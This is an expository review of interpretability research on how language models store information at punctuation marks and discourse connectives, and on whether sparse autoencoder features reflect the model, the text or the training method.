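A full stop or comma may hold information about the words before it. The full stop is the first token at which the model has read the whole sentence. If later tokens get the sentence's content from the full stop, a feature active on full stops may have more to do with the sentence than with the punctuation.

### Deleting a mark and blanking its vector

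Researchers remove punctuation in two ways, which answer different questions. Suppose a text contains "John hates parties, but he went".

If we delete the comma from the input, the model can still collect the same information elsewhere, for example at "but". A drop in accuracy shows that the comma helped, but perhaps only because the text is harder to follow without it.

To test whether the model uses information at the comma, we can let it read the original text and blank the comma by replacing its vector with zeros or an average after a chosen layer. Later layers can no longer read what that vector held, but they can still read anything that other tokens copied from it in earlier layers, so the result depends on the layer we choose. Deleting the comma tests whether the model needs a comma in the text.

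### Rebuilding the text from one token

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector, e, and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier words from it. The score is

C = −log P(all earlier words | e)

A lower score means a better reconstruction. For ten earlier words, C is 6.9 if the copy gives each correct word a probability of 50% and 23.0 if it gives each a probability of 10%.

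On Wikipedia text, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had scores among the highest. The score also depends on how easily the copy can guess the earlier words, so it doesn't measure only what the vector contains.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied full stops in seven open models. They trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding sentence from the model's vector at the full stop. It reproduced sentences like "The spy helped the poet" without error, although the vocabulary allowed about 100,000 such sentences. For more complex sentences, it typically got every word right more than half the time.

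They also asked how the vector encodes the sentence. They approximated it by a sum of terms, each pairing a word with a role, followed by a linear transformation:

vector ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f stands for a word, r for its role, and ⊗ for multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The role of "spy" could be its position (second from the left and fourth from the right) or its place in the dependency tree. In complex sentences, positions gave much better approximations than places in the tree. The vectors at full stops therefore seem to record mainly word order rather than syntax. Asking for the words in order may favour this result, although follow-up analyses supported it.

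As McCoy and colleagues point out, this experiment doesn't show that the language models use the information, because a newly trained network extracted it.

### Deleting punctuation, articles and stopwords

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the input on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through up to 4,000 tokens of text. In one condition, they instructed GPT-4o to select which punctuation marks and stopwords (common function words such as "and" and "the") to delete while preserving the meaning.

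| Deleted | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong-4k | Mistral-7B, BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Articles | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.368 |
| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 | 0.322 |
| Stopwords | 0.365 | 0.331 | 0.324 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 | 0.314 |
| GPT-4o's choice | 0.403 | 0.360 | 0.312 |

Across the four models tested, deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MMLU and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong-4k. Deleting articles did not change Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong-4k. Deleting stopwords lowered MMLU accuracy more, but stopwords carry more meaning. If the stopword list included "not", as many do, deleting it would have reversed the meaning of some questions. The paper's summary singles out commas, but no condition removed only commas, so the results don't show the effect of commas alone.

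For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on BABILong-4k, GPT-4o's careful deletions hurt performance slightly more than deleting every candidate token, although they should have hurt it less. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise, or uneven editing may itself make text harder for the models to process.

Removing punctuation may cause larger losses on long texts because models store facts at punctuation marks, or because thousands of words without a full stop are hard to follow, as they would be for a person. Only blanking can distinguish between these explanations.

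### Sentiment at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) directly altered the vectors at commas. They found a direction in the residual stream that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They then gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ends with "John feels very", and the model should prefer "excited" if John loves parties and "nervous" if he hates them.

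To find where the model kept this information, they patched in vectors from a version of the story with the tastes reversed.

| Patched tokens | Change in preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, with the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words that expressed the opinion. Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed during these tests, because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas. The figures therefore measure the effect of the information the model takes from the commas when it attends to them as usual.

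The effect grew with distance. In a version with full stops, they inserted irrelevant text after each opinion and measured the ratio of the effect of patching the full stops to the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This result came from one kind of story, and they describe it as a first step.

They repeated the test on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full effect. Removing random directions from every token changed accuracy by less than 1%. When they replaced the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector, accuracy fell to 81%, so almost everything the commas contributed to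 this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction captures sentiment completely, but replacing the entire vector would also remove anything the direction missed.

Sentiment also collects at words, not just at punctuation. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues used prompts like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Attention heads gathered the sentiment at the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. A token may collect sentiment because it comes after the opinion and adds little meaning of its own. Removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of ordinary words after the opinions would help show whether commas are special.

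### Full stops and question marks in three models

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 small with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, all fine-tuned on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers are true, false and unknown.

They then set vectors to zero after one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors for the full stops and the question mark, they called these marks necessary at that layer. If accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the other vectors, they called the marks sufficient. In GPT-2, the marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers, all near the output. In DeepSeek, this was true only in the first of 24 layers, although the marks were also sufficient in the last.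 In Gemma, the marks were sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but they were not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

In GPT-2, the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself in the last five layers, whereas the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. The question mark is the last token of the prompt, and GPT-2 normally computes its answer from the vector at the last token. After the final layer, any token in that position would be necessary and sufficient, so the late result may have little to do with punctuation. By the same reasoning, the question mark should be necessary in the last layers of DeepSeek and Gemma. It wasn't, so those models may have produced their answers at a different token, which would make the comparison between models less informative.

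Zeroing can also mislead because it puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. GPT-2's accuracy was high when Chauhan and colleagues left only the question mark after layer 4, but it gradually fell as they restored more of the words and kept the full stops at zero. They suggest that the other tokens diluted the question mark's signal. A vector can therefore pass the test for sufficiency when the other tokens are zeroed, but fail to determine the answer when the other words are present.

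In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vector at a full stop with one from a different prompt instead of with zeros. They took the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple", put it at the full stop after "Dave is nice", and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the transferred fact was about 20% in most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma.

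When Chauhan and colleagues transferred the words of the sentence without the full stop, the effect in GPT-2 and DeepSeek had largely disappeared by that same layer. This is better evidence that a full stop temporarily holds the content of its sentence, at least in those two models. They suggest that Gemma may differ because it has a longer context window than GPT-2 or because it was trained partly on another model's outputs. They also fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but only small added matrices in the other two models, so the difference could come from the fine-tuning itself.

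The first full stop in a text can have a different role. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) traced which components of Llama 2 7B contribute to the vector at each token. At the first full stop, nearly all attention and MLP steps contributed almost nothing, except in the first and last few layers. Until the last three layers, this position functioned for later tokens like the special token that marks the start of a text. The same happened at the dot in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence.

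Start tokens often serve as attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. If a full stop has this role, setting its vector to zero could disrupt attention throughout the text, and accuracy could collapse even if the vector held no information about the sentence. Replacing the vector with an average, as Tigges and colleagues did for commas, should disrupt attention less.

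In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Gemma models gates that scale down the output of each attention and MLP step. They trained the gates to stay as low as possible without harming predictions. Early layers used more computation on the start token and punctuation, and deeper layers used more on content words. Either storing a sentence or setting up an attention sink could explain the extra computation at punctuation.

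Vectors at full stops contain a lot of information about the preceding sentence in every model that McCoy and colleagues tested. Evidence that a model uses this information comes from particular models and tasks, so it does not support the general claim that language models store context at punctuation. The negative result for Gemma is a reason to test each new model separately.

### From clause boundaries to relations between clauses

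Punctuation can show where a clause ends, but it seldom shows how the clause relates to the next one. Many features are limited in the same way. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, for example, the label for feature 22999 describes marks that signal the transition between sentences or clauses. Even if the label is right, a feature that responds to such marks would not distinguish a cause from a contrast.

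Chauhan and colleagues studied one such relation, the conditional. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the vector at "happy" with one for "great" and asked whether Dave was great. When they made the replacement in GPT-2's first layer, about half of the answers followed it, but only about 5% did by layer 6, apparently because information about the word had already passed to later tokens. With "All blue things are nice", the rate stayed at 40% or more in every layer of all three models. They conclude that the models keep processing such statements throughout their layers. However, there are only three possible answers, so a steady 40% could also mean that the models often gave the expected answer without the replacement.

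Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, studied a wider range of relations with a completion task. The model reads two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and then the beginning "Bob is hungry, so". It should choose the first ending, or the second if "but" replaces "so". The two prompts form a minimal pair because they differ only in the connective.

The examples come from collections in which linguists had labeled how clauses relate. GPT-4o mini wrote the alternative endings, and one of the researchers checked 40 of them and found them all valid. After Miao and Kan fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on part of the data, it chose the correct ending about 80% of the time.

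### A circuit of about 200 connections

To find the circuit for a relation, Miao and Kan ran the model on the "but" version and used attribution patching to estimate how much each connection would move it towards the "so" ending if it carried its value from the "so" version. They ranked the connections by the size of their average effect and patched them in that order. Their measure of success was

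faithfulness = preference after patching / preference of the full model with "so"

Suppose the model favors the right ending by 4 with "so" and the wrong one by 4 with "but". Faithfulness starts at −100%, reaches 0% when the model favors neither ending, and reaches 90% when it favors the right one by 3.6. Averaged over 13 relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of those considered, were enough to reach roughly 90% faithfulness.

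The percentage sounds smaller than it is because each connection joins a whole attention head or MLP step to another and carries a vector. In the circuit for closing Python strings, a connection was a single weight. The rest of the model also kept running on the "but" prompt, which has the same beginning and the same two endings. The test therefore shows that the 200 connections can switch the model's choice, but not that they could make the choice without the rest of the model.

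Randomly chosen connections had almost no effect until there were about 1,000 of them, so the selection clearly matters. A more demanding comparison used a circuit for a task about names, in which the model completes "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". This circuit reached about 50% faithfulness, and any positive score means that the average preference had switched to the right ending. For the relations expressed by "and" and "in other words", the name circuit did at least as well as the discourse circuits. Part of what the discourse circuits do may therefore be general operations, such as copying one of the listed options.

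### Transfer between annotation schemes

Linguists disagree about how to classify discourse relations. Miao and Kan found their circuits using the scheme of the Penn Discourse Treebank, then tested them on three other collections. One uses the same scheme but covers different genres, and the other two use different schemes, RST and SDRT. Miao and Kan matched the categories by hand, pairing "Explanation" in SDRT with "Reason" in the Penn scheme, for example.

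With about 200 connections, the Penn circuits did nearly as well as circuits found separately for each collection. SDRT was the hardest collection, with a faithfulness of 50% after 100 connections. Its texts are chat messages from players of a board game, and some failures involved exclamations or missing subjects, which are rare in the Penn data.

This is some evidence that the circuits don't depend on one set of categories. But all four collections used the same task format and connectives from one list, which would make transfer easier. Any two circuits for different relations also share about 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, compared with about 20 shared with the name circuit. Within the Penn data, a larger overlap did not predict better transfer from one relation to another (r = −0.007).

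Miao and Kan then looked for circuits for antonyms, synonyms, negation, modality (words such as "might" and "must") and coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. In the lower layers, every connection in the discourse circuits also belonged to at least one of these circuits. Connections found only in the discourse circuits mostly started in layers 8 to 16 and ended in layers 10 to 20. They conclude that lower layers handle general linguistic properties and upper layers handle discourse, much as the studies of features in successive layers suggested. However, the prompts for the five properties were similar to those for discourse, so some of the shared connections could reflect the prompt format rather than general linguistic properties.

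### Why a circuit is not a feature

A feature has a strength at each token, so we can check whether it is active wherever one clause gives the reason for another. A circuit for the same relation is a set of connections that affect the model's answer in one task. It has no strength at each token and doesn't show which direction, if any, represents "reason". The vector on a connection could contain a single feature for the relation, several features for words like "because", or something that no dictionary has captured. Miao and Kan chose not to use sparse autoencoders because they wanted to describe processing across the whole model.

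A feature for a discourse relation could also exist without being part of the circuit, just as some plural-noun features in Pythia-70M had no effect on the verb.

The completion task always includes a connective, so its circuits may respond to particular words and not to the relation. "Bob is hungry. He goes to the canteen." expresses a result without "so". To find a feature that represents the relation, we could look for one that is active in the second sentence with or without the connective, and inactive after "Bob is hungry. The canteen is closed." We could then ablate that feature in the completion task and see whether the model still chooses the right ending.

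## Whether the features belong to the model, the text or the method

A syntactic feature can appear in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for at least three reasons. The language model may have learned to represent the property and use it to predict the next token. The text may contain such a strong regularity that any network processing it, even an untrained one, would produce a similar feature. Or the autoencoder may have created the feature because it lowered the autoencoder's loss.

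The explanations can overlap. A model learns about quotation marks from regularities in text, and an autoencoder may then divide what the model learned in a way the model does not. Still, each explanation suggests a different control.

| Explanation | Control | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Change the feature while the model runs | Predictions change in a way that fits the feature |
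| The text has the regularity | Train a dictionary on a model with random weights | The feature appears anyway |
| The autoencoder created the feature | Train other dictionaries on the same activations | The feature disappears or comes apart |

### Dictionaries trained on random models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Each matrix kept the same numbers but lost whatever it had learned. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

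Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later got less reassuring results with larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several random versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones.

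In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred. But the random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which fits the 2023 result for an even smaller model.

A random network can have interpretable features because it still treats the same token in the same way each time. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

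Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same, so a dictionary could still recover it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random MLP preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. They leave open whether that explains the results for whole transformers.

They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest passages:

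H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy H of 0, and one that is equally active on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features still activated on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that sparse autoencoders may find something learned in trained models, but they argue that high average label scores do not show it.

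### Why punctuation is the hardest case

Full stops are very common, and usually have the same token and embedding wherever they occur. A dictionary can therefore learn a full-stop feature from a model with random weights, as Bricken and colleagues found, and the label "full stops" would probably score very well. Finding such a feature in a trained model provides almost no evidence about what the model has learned.

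A plural-noun feature is better evidence because "women" and "voters" are different tokens, and there is no reason to expect random embeddings to give them a common direction. But the control must use random embeddings too. One of Heap and colleagues' randomized models kept the trained embeddings, which in Pythia-70M already contain plural-noun features.

Entropy is not much help with punctuation because it ignores context. The 57 recorded passages for feature 19425 of GPT-2 small have 49 double quotation marks, seven single ones and one pair of apostrophes. If we count each passage equally, the entropy is only 0.66 bits, compared with 5.6 for a feature spread evenly over 50 plural nouns. By this measure, 19425 looks like a feature a random model could produce. But it seems to respond to a lone mark only when a quotation is already open, which cannot be determined from the token alone.

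A better control would compare the same token in two positions. Researchers could collect lone quotation marks that open a paragraph and lone quotation marks that close a quotation, then find the feature that best separates the two groups in a trained model and in one with random weights. The random model might do better than chance, because its attention also carries some information from earlier tokens. If the trained model's feature separated the marks much better, the difference would have to come from learning.

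Bricken and colleagues also noticed that single-token features make little sense as units of an MLP. The embedding of "P" is enough for a model to learn which tokens tend to follow it, so the MLP isn't needed for that. They suggest that a small dictionary merges many features for "P" in different contexts into one. If so, even a plain full-stop feature in a trained model could combine several more specific ones.

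### Effects on the output

The loss of a sparse autoencoder depends only on the activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. If a feature that is active on Arabic text also makes the model more likely to write Arabic, that match can't come from the autoencoder's training alone. Bricken and colleagues found such a match for their Arabic feature. When they set it to zero, the model predicted Arabic characters less well but predicted a full stop, which other scripts also use, slightly better. The experiments on subject-verb agreement provide the same kind of evidence for grammatical features.

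The argument is weaker for punctuation. If a full-stop feature makes capital letters more likely, the model must have learned what follows a full stop, but any direction that identifies the token could have this effect. The result would show that the model uses full stops, but not that it represents sentence boundaries. Evidence for that would require the feature either to have a different effect at the dot in "Dr." than at the end of a sentence, or not to activate at the dot in "Dr." at all.

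### Similar features in separately trained models

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random starting points, then trained a dictionary on each. For every feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

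Output weights agreed less well. The two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their output weights. The features for "pone", the journal abbreviation, had correlations of 0.98 and below zero. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and the weights for all the other tokens were probably interference from superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each feature's strength by its output weight for the token that actually came next:

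contribution at token t = f(t) · w(next token)

Features with similar activations usually had similar contributions, so they were helping to predict the same tokens.

These results make it unlikely that a typical feature is an accident of one training run. However, they don't show whether the features come from the model or the text, because both transformers learned from the same data. Two transformers with random weights would presumably share a full-stop feature as well. The 0.46 correlation is between the two trained transformers' neurons, so it doesn't show how much similarity the text alone would produce. It would be useful to know the median correlation between dictionaries trained on two transformers with random weights.

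They don't rule out the method either, since the same loss would reward the same joint features in both dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues accept this point. Other researchers have found less agreement between dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the learned features depended heavily on the autoencoder's settings and starting point.

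### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the method by making parts of the autoencoder random and leaving the language model intact. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions instead, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features switched on. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting values at 0.8 or above. They included this baseline because they had noticed that ordinary training also leaves directions near their starting points.

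They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them on four common tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These small differences show that severely restricting what the autoencoder can learn hardly changes its results on the usual tests. They don't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the features in the third baseline are still partly learned. A direction at the limit has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting direction and u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. The learned part accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length. The encoder could also learn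 freely, so each feature could still become active on suitable text.

Synthetic data gives a more direct measure because the correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right number of features and the right budget. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about two thirds of the variance.

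In a more realistic version, some directions were active on about 6% of examples and others on only three in a million. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the directions, and the three other types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. If language models resemble this data, a dictionary is more likely to represent commas correctly than a rare construction. But the directions in this experiment were active independently of one another, whereas grammatical properties often depend on each other.

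### Feature absorption

Some properties imply others. The word "short" always starts with S, for example, and "women" is always a plural noun. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that sparse autoencoders handle such pairs badly, because the more specific feature takes over the direction of the general one and the general feature switches off.

The reason is the same reduction in the L1 penalty that favoured a joint feature for quotation marks in political text. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, representing them separately gives a penalty of 2, while a single combined direction gives √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature can also replace the one for "short", because "short" never occurs without its initial S. Political text and quotation marks do occur apart, so a dictionary needs a third feature to represent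 their combination.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the latent for the general feature failed to activate whenever the specific feature was present. They also proved that this solution has a lower loss than one that recovers the features correctly.

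The same thing happens in real dictionaries. Feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is off at "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is. But at "short" it is about five times as strong as feature 6510 is when active, so it contributes roughly the same amount of information about the first letter.

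To test whether the model used that information, Chanin and colleagues asked it to name the first letter of "short". Ablating feature 1085 had a much larger effect on the answer than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from 1085's direction before ablating it. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

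An ablation can therefore show that a feature's direction contains something the model uses, but not that the dictionary has divided the features correctly. Feature 1085 clearly affects spelling, but the model does not necessarily treat "short" and its first letter as one unit. The experiments on agreement have the same limit.

Absorption is another possible explanation for feature 19425. Its direction might represent the end of any quotation, with features for merged tokens such as `,"` and `."` absorbing it at those tokens. The feature would then seem to respond only to lone marks, even though the model represented the end of every quotation. One could test this by measuring how far the activations at merged closing marks point along 19425's direction, compared with those at ordinary commas and full stops. Part of the similarity might come from the shared quotation mark, so merged tokens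 that open a quotation, such as `("`, would be a useful comparison.

### Units that change with the dictionary

Even without absorption, different dictionaries might divide the same activations differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a single correct list of features. Such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its features could not be split into simpler ones.

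One test of completeness moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the new feature duplicated it. The test compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries had both kinds of feature, and those that added information showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

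Some features in the larger dictionaries looked like combinations of features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favors one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", even though the combined feature adds no information.

Training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features can split features that combine several concepts. In one experiment, this split a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The method might also split a feature for quotation marks in political text into one part for quotation and another for politics.

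That result would be evidence, but not proof, that the method created the feature. The second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it may introduce combinations of its own. The model could also use "Einstein" as a unit even if the feature's direction is close to the sum of three others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct list of features exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

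### Words paired with syntactic positions

A joint feature could also reflect a model that combines properties systematically. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from August 2026, proposes that models represent a sentence as a sum of words paired with their positions. It uses the same formula that McCoy and colleagues applied to full stops. For "the actor will see the chef", the formula is

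vector ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Each word and each position has its own vector, and ⊗ pairs them as before. The test sentences all had this form and used 77 occupations and five verbs. This gives 159 possible word-position pairs, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but the formula builds them all from 82 word vectors and three position vectors.

The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the final full stop's vector in three language models, and more than 90% in three models designed to represent whole sentences. It also correctly predicted that replacing "actor" with "linguist" would shift the vector by nearly the same amount regardless of the verb and object. In the shift

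W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

all the other terms cancel out.

On this account, "actor as subject" is a real direction in the model but not a basic unit. A dictionary that gives it a separate feature captures a combination the model makes, but not the rule for making it. Bricken and colleagues similarly suggested that token-in-context features might form a family defined by a token and a context.

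The account could be extended to quotation marks in political text by treating the topic as if it were a position. We would then compare the activation x at four kinds of token:

x(mark, political) − x(mark, other) − x(word, political) + x(word, other)

If the model adds a vector for the token and a vector for the topic, the result is zero. If it pairs them, the result is W((mark − word) ⊗ (political − other)), which is usually not zero. This is the interaction from the 2×2 test, measured on whole activations. No sparse autoencoder is involved, so its loss can't have created the combination. Other differences between the passages could still produce an interaction, so this test would need matched sentences too.

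The evidence so far comes only from sentences in which the subject comes first and the object last, so it can't distinguish syntactic position from word order. Passive sentences such as "the chef was seen by the actor" would help, because they put the person seen before the person who sees.

### A different loss gives different features

Changing the autoencoder's loss while keeping the language model the same is another way to test the method. The temporal sparse autoencoders of Bhalla and colleagues are a good example, because they aim to separate slowly changing meaning from token-level grammar. The loss is

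loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + contrast

The "high-level" fifth of the features has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself. The other features then help to reconstruct what remains. The contrast term compares the high-level features at a token with those at the previous token and with those from other passages. For token i in a batch, one half of the term is

−ln( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

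where s_ii is the cosine similarity to the previous token in the same passage and s_ij is the similarity to a token from passage j. The other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction.

With two passages, similarities of 0.9 within the passage and 0.1 across passages give a loss of 0.37. If the features never changed, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The loss term is therefore lower for features that are stable within a passage but differ between passages.

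On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal version and a comparable autoencoder without the contrast term both reconstructed 75% of the variance, and the labels for both scored 0.83. The temporal version's high-level features changed less from token to token and better predicted the subject of exam questions, while its dictionary as a whole lost little or no information about parts of speech.

The separation is only partial. The low-level features contain less information about meaning, but grammatical information is spread about equally over the two groups. This makes sense because the high-level features have to reconstruct the whole activation, including its grammar. The new loss did not remove absorption. The average absorption rate was 0.24 with the contrast term and 0.22 without it. This difference is much smaller than the variation between letters or features in the test.

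Details of the loss also affected how much grammar the dictionary captured. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token in Pythia-160M with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it, the features became 11 percentage points better at identifying the passage and 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. The large share of syntactic features in ordinary dictionaries is therefore partly a result of the method, so it does not reliably measure how much of a model's processing concerns syntax.

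### Comparisons with simpler methods

A probe trained on labelled examples may detect a known property better than a feature dictionary does. In the study of absorption, no dictionary matched a simple linear probe at identifying the first letters of words. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the probe had labels and could use every dimension of the activation, but it shows that the activation contained information that the best single feature missed. Dictionaries with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall on this task, and those with many had the reverse.

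Bhalla et al. and Korznikov et al. also cite two critical studies from 2025. Kantamneni et al. tested sparse autoencoders as a basis for probes, and Korznikov et al. cite this study as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks. *AxBench*, by Wu et al., compared ways of steering models. According to its title, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

In steering tests on 30 features, temporal autoencoders changed the topic of the output with less damage to its coherence than earlier dictionaries did. Ordinary features often made the model repeat a token when the researchers raised them too far. But the comparison included only other sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't answer the criticism in *AxBench*.

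Researchers can also work without a dictionary. One reason to try is Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons form an equally sparse basis. Another approach, used in the 2026 study of weight-sparse transformers, is to interpret individual weights, though mainly in models trained to have few connections. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not reject dictionaries in their 2026 survey, but their warning about inactive features applies to absorption. If a plural-noun feature is inactive at "women", this may only mean that another feature has taken its place.

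Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that they are mainly useful for finding things nobody thought to label. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on pairs of chatbot responses, where people had chosen the less harmful response in each pair. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, but so were features labelled "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases", which have no obvious connection with harm.

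Length was the explanation. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, because people often preferred a short, unhelpful reply to a longer one that complied with a harmful request. The longer replies contained more quotations and connecting phrases. A researcher who had trained probes only for harmful topics would probably have missed this. The quotation feature was useful even though the experiment did not establish whether the language model uses it as a unit.
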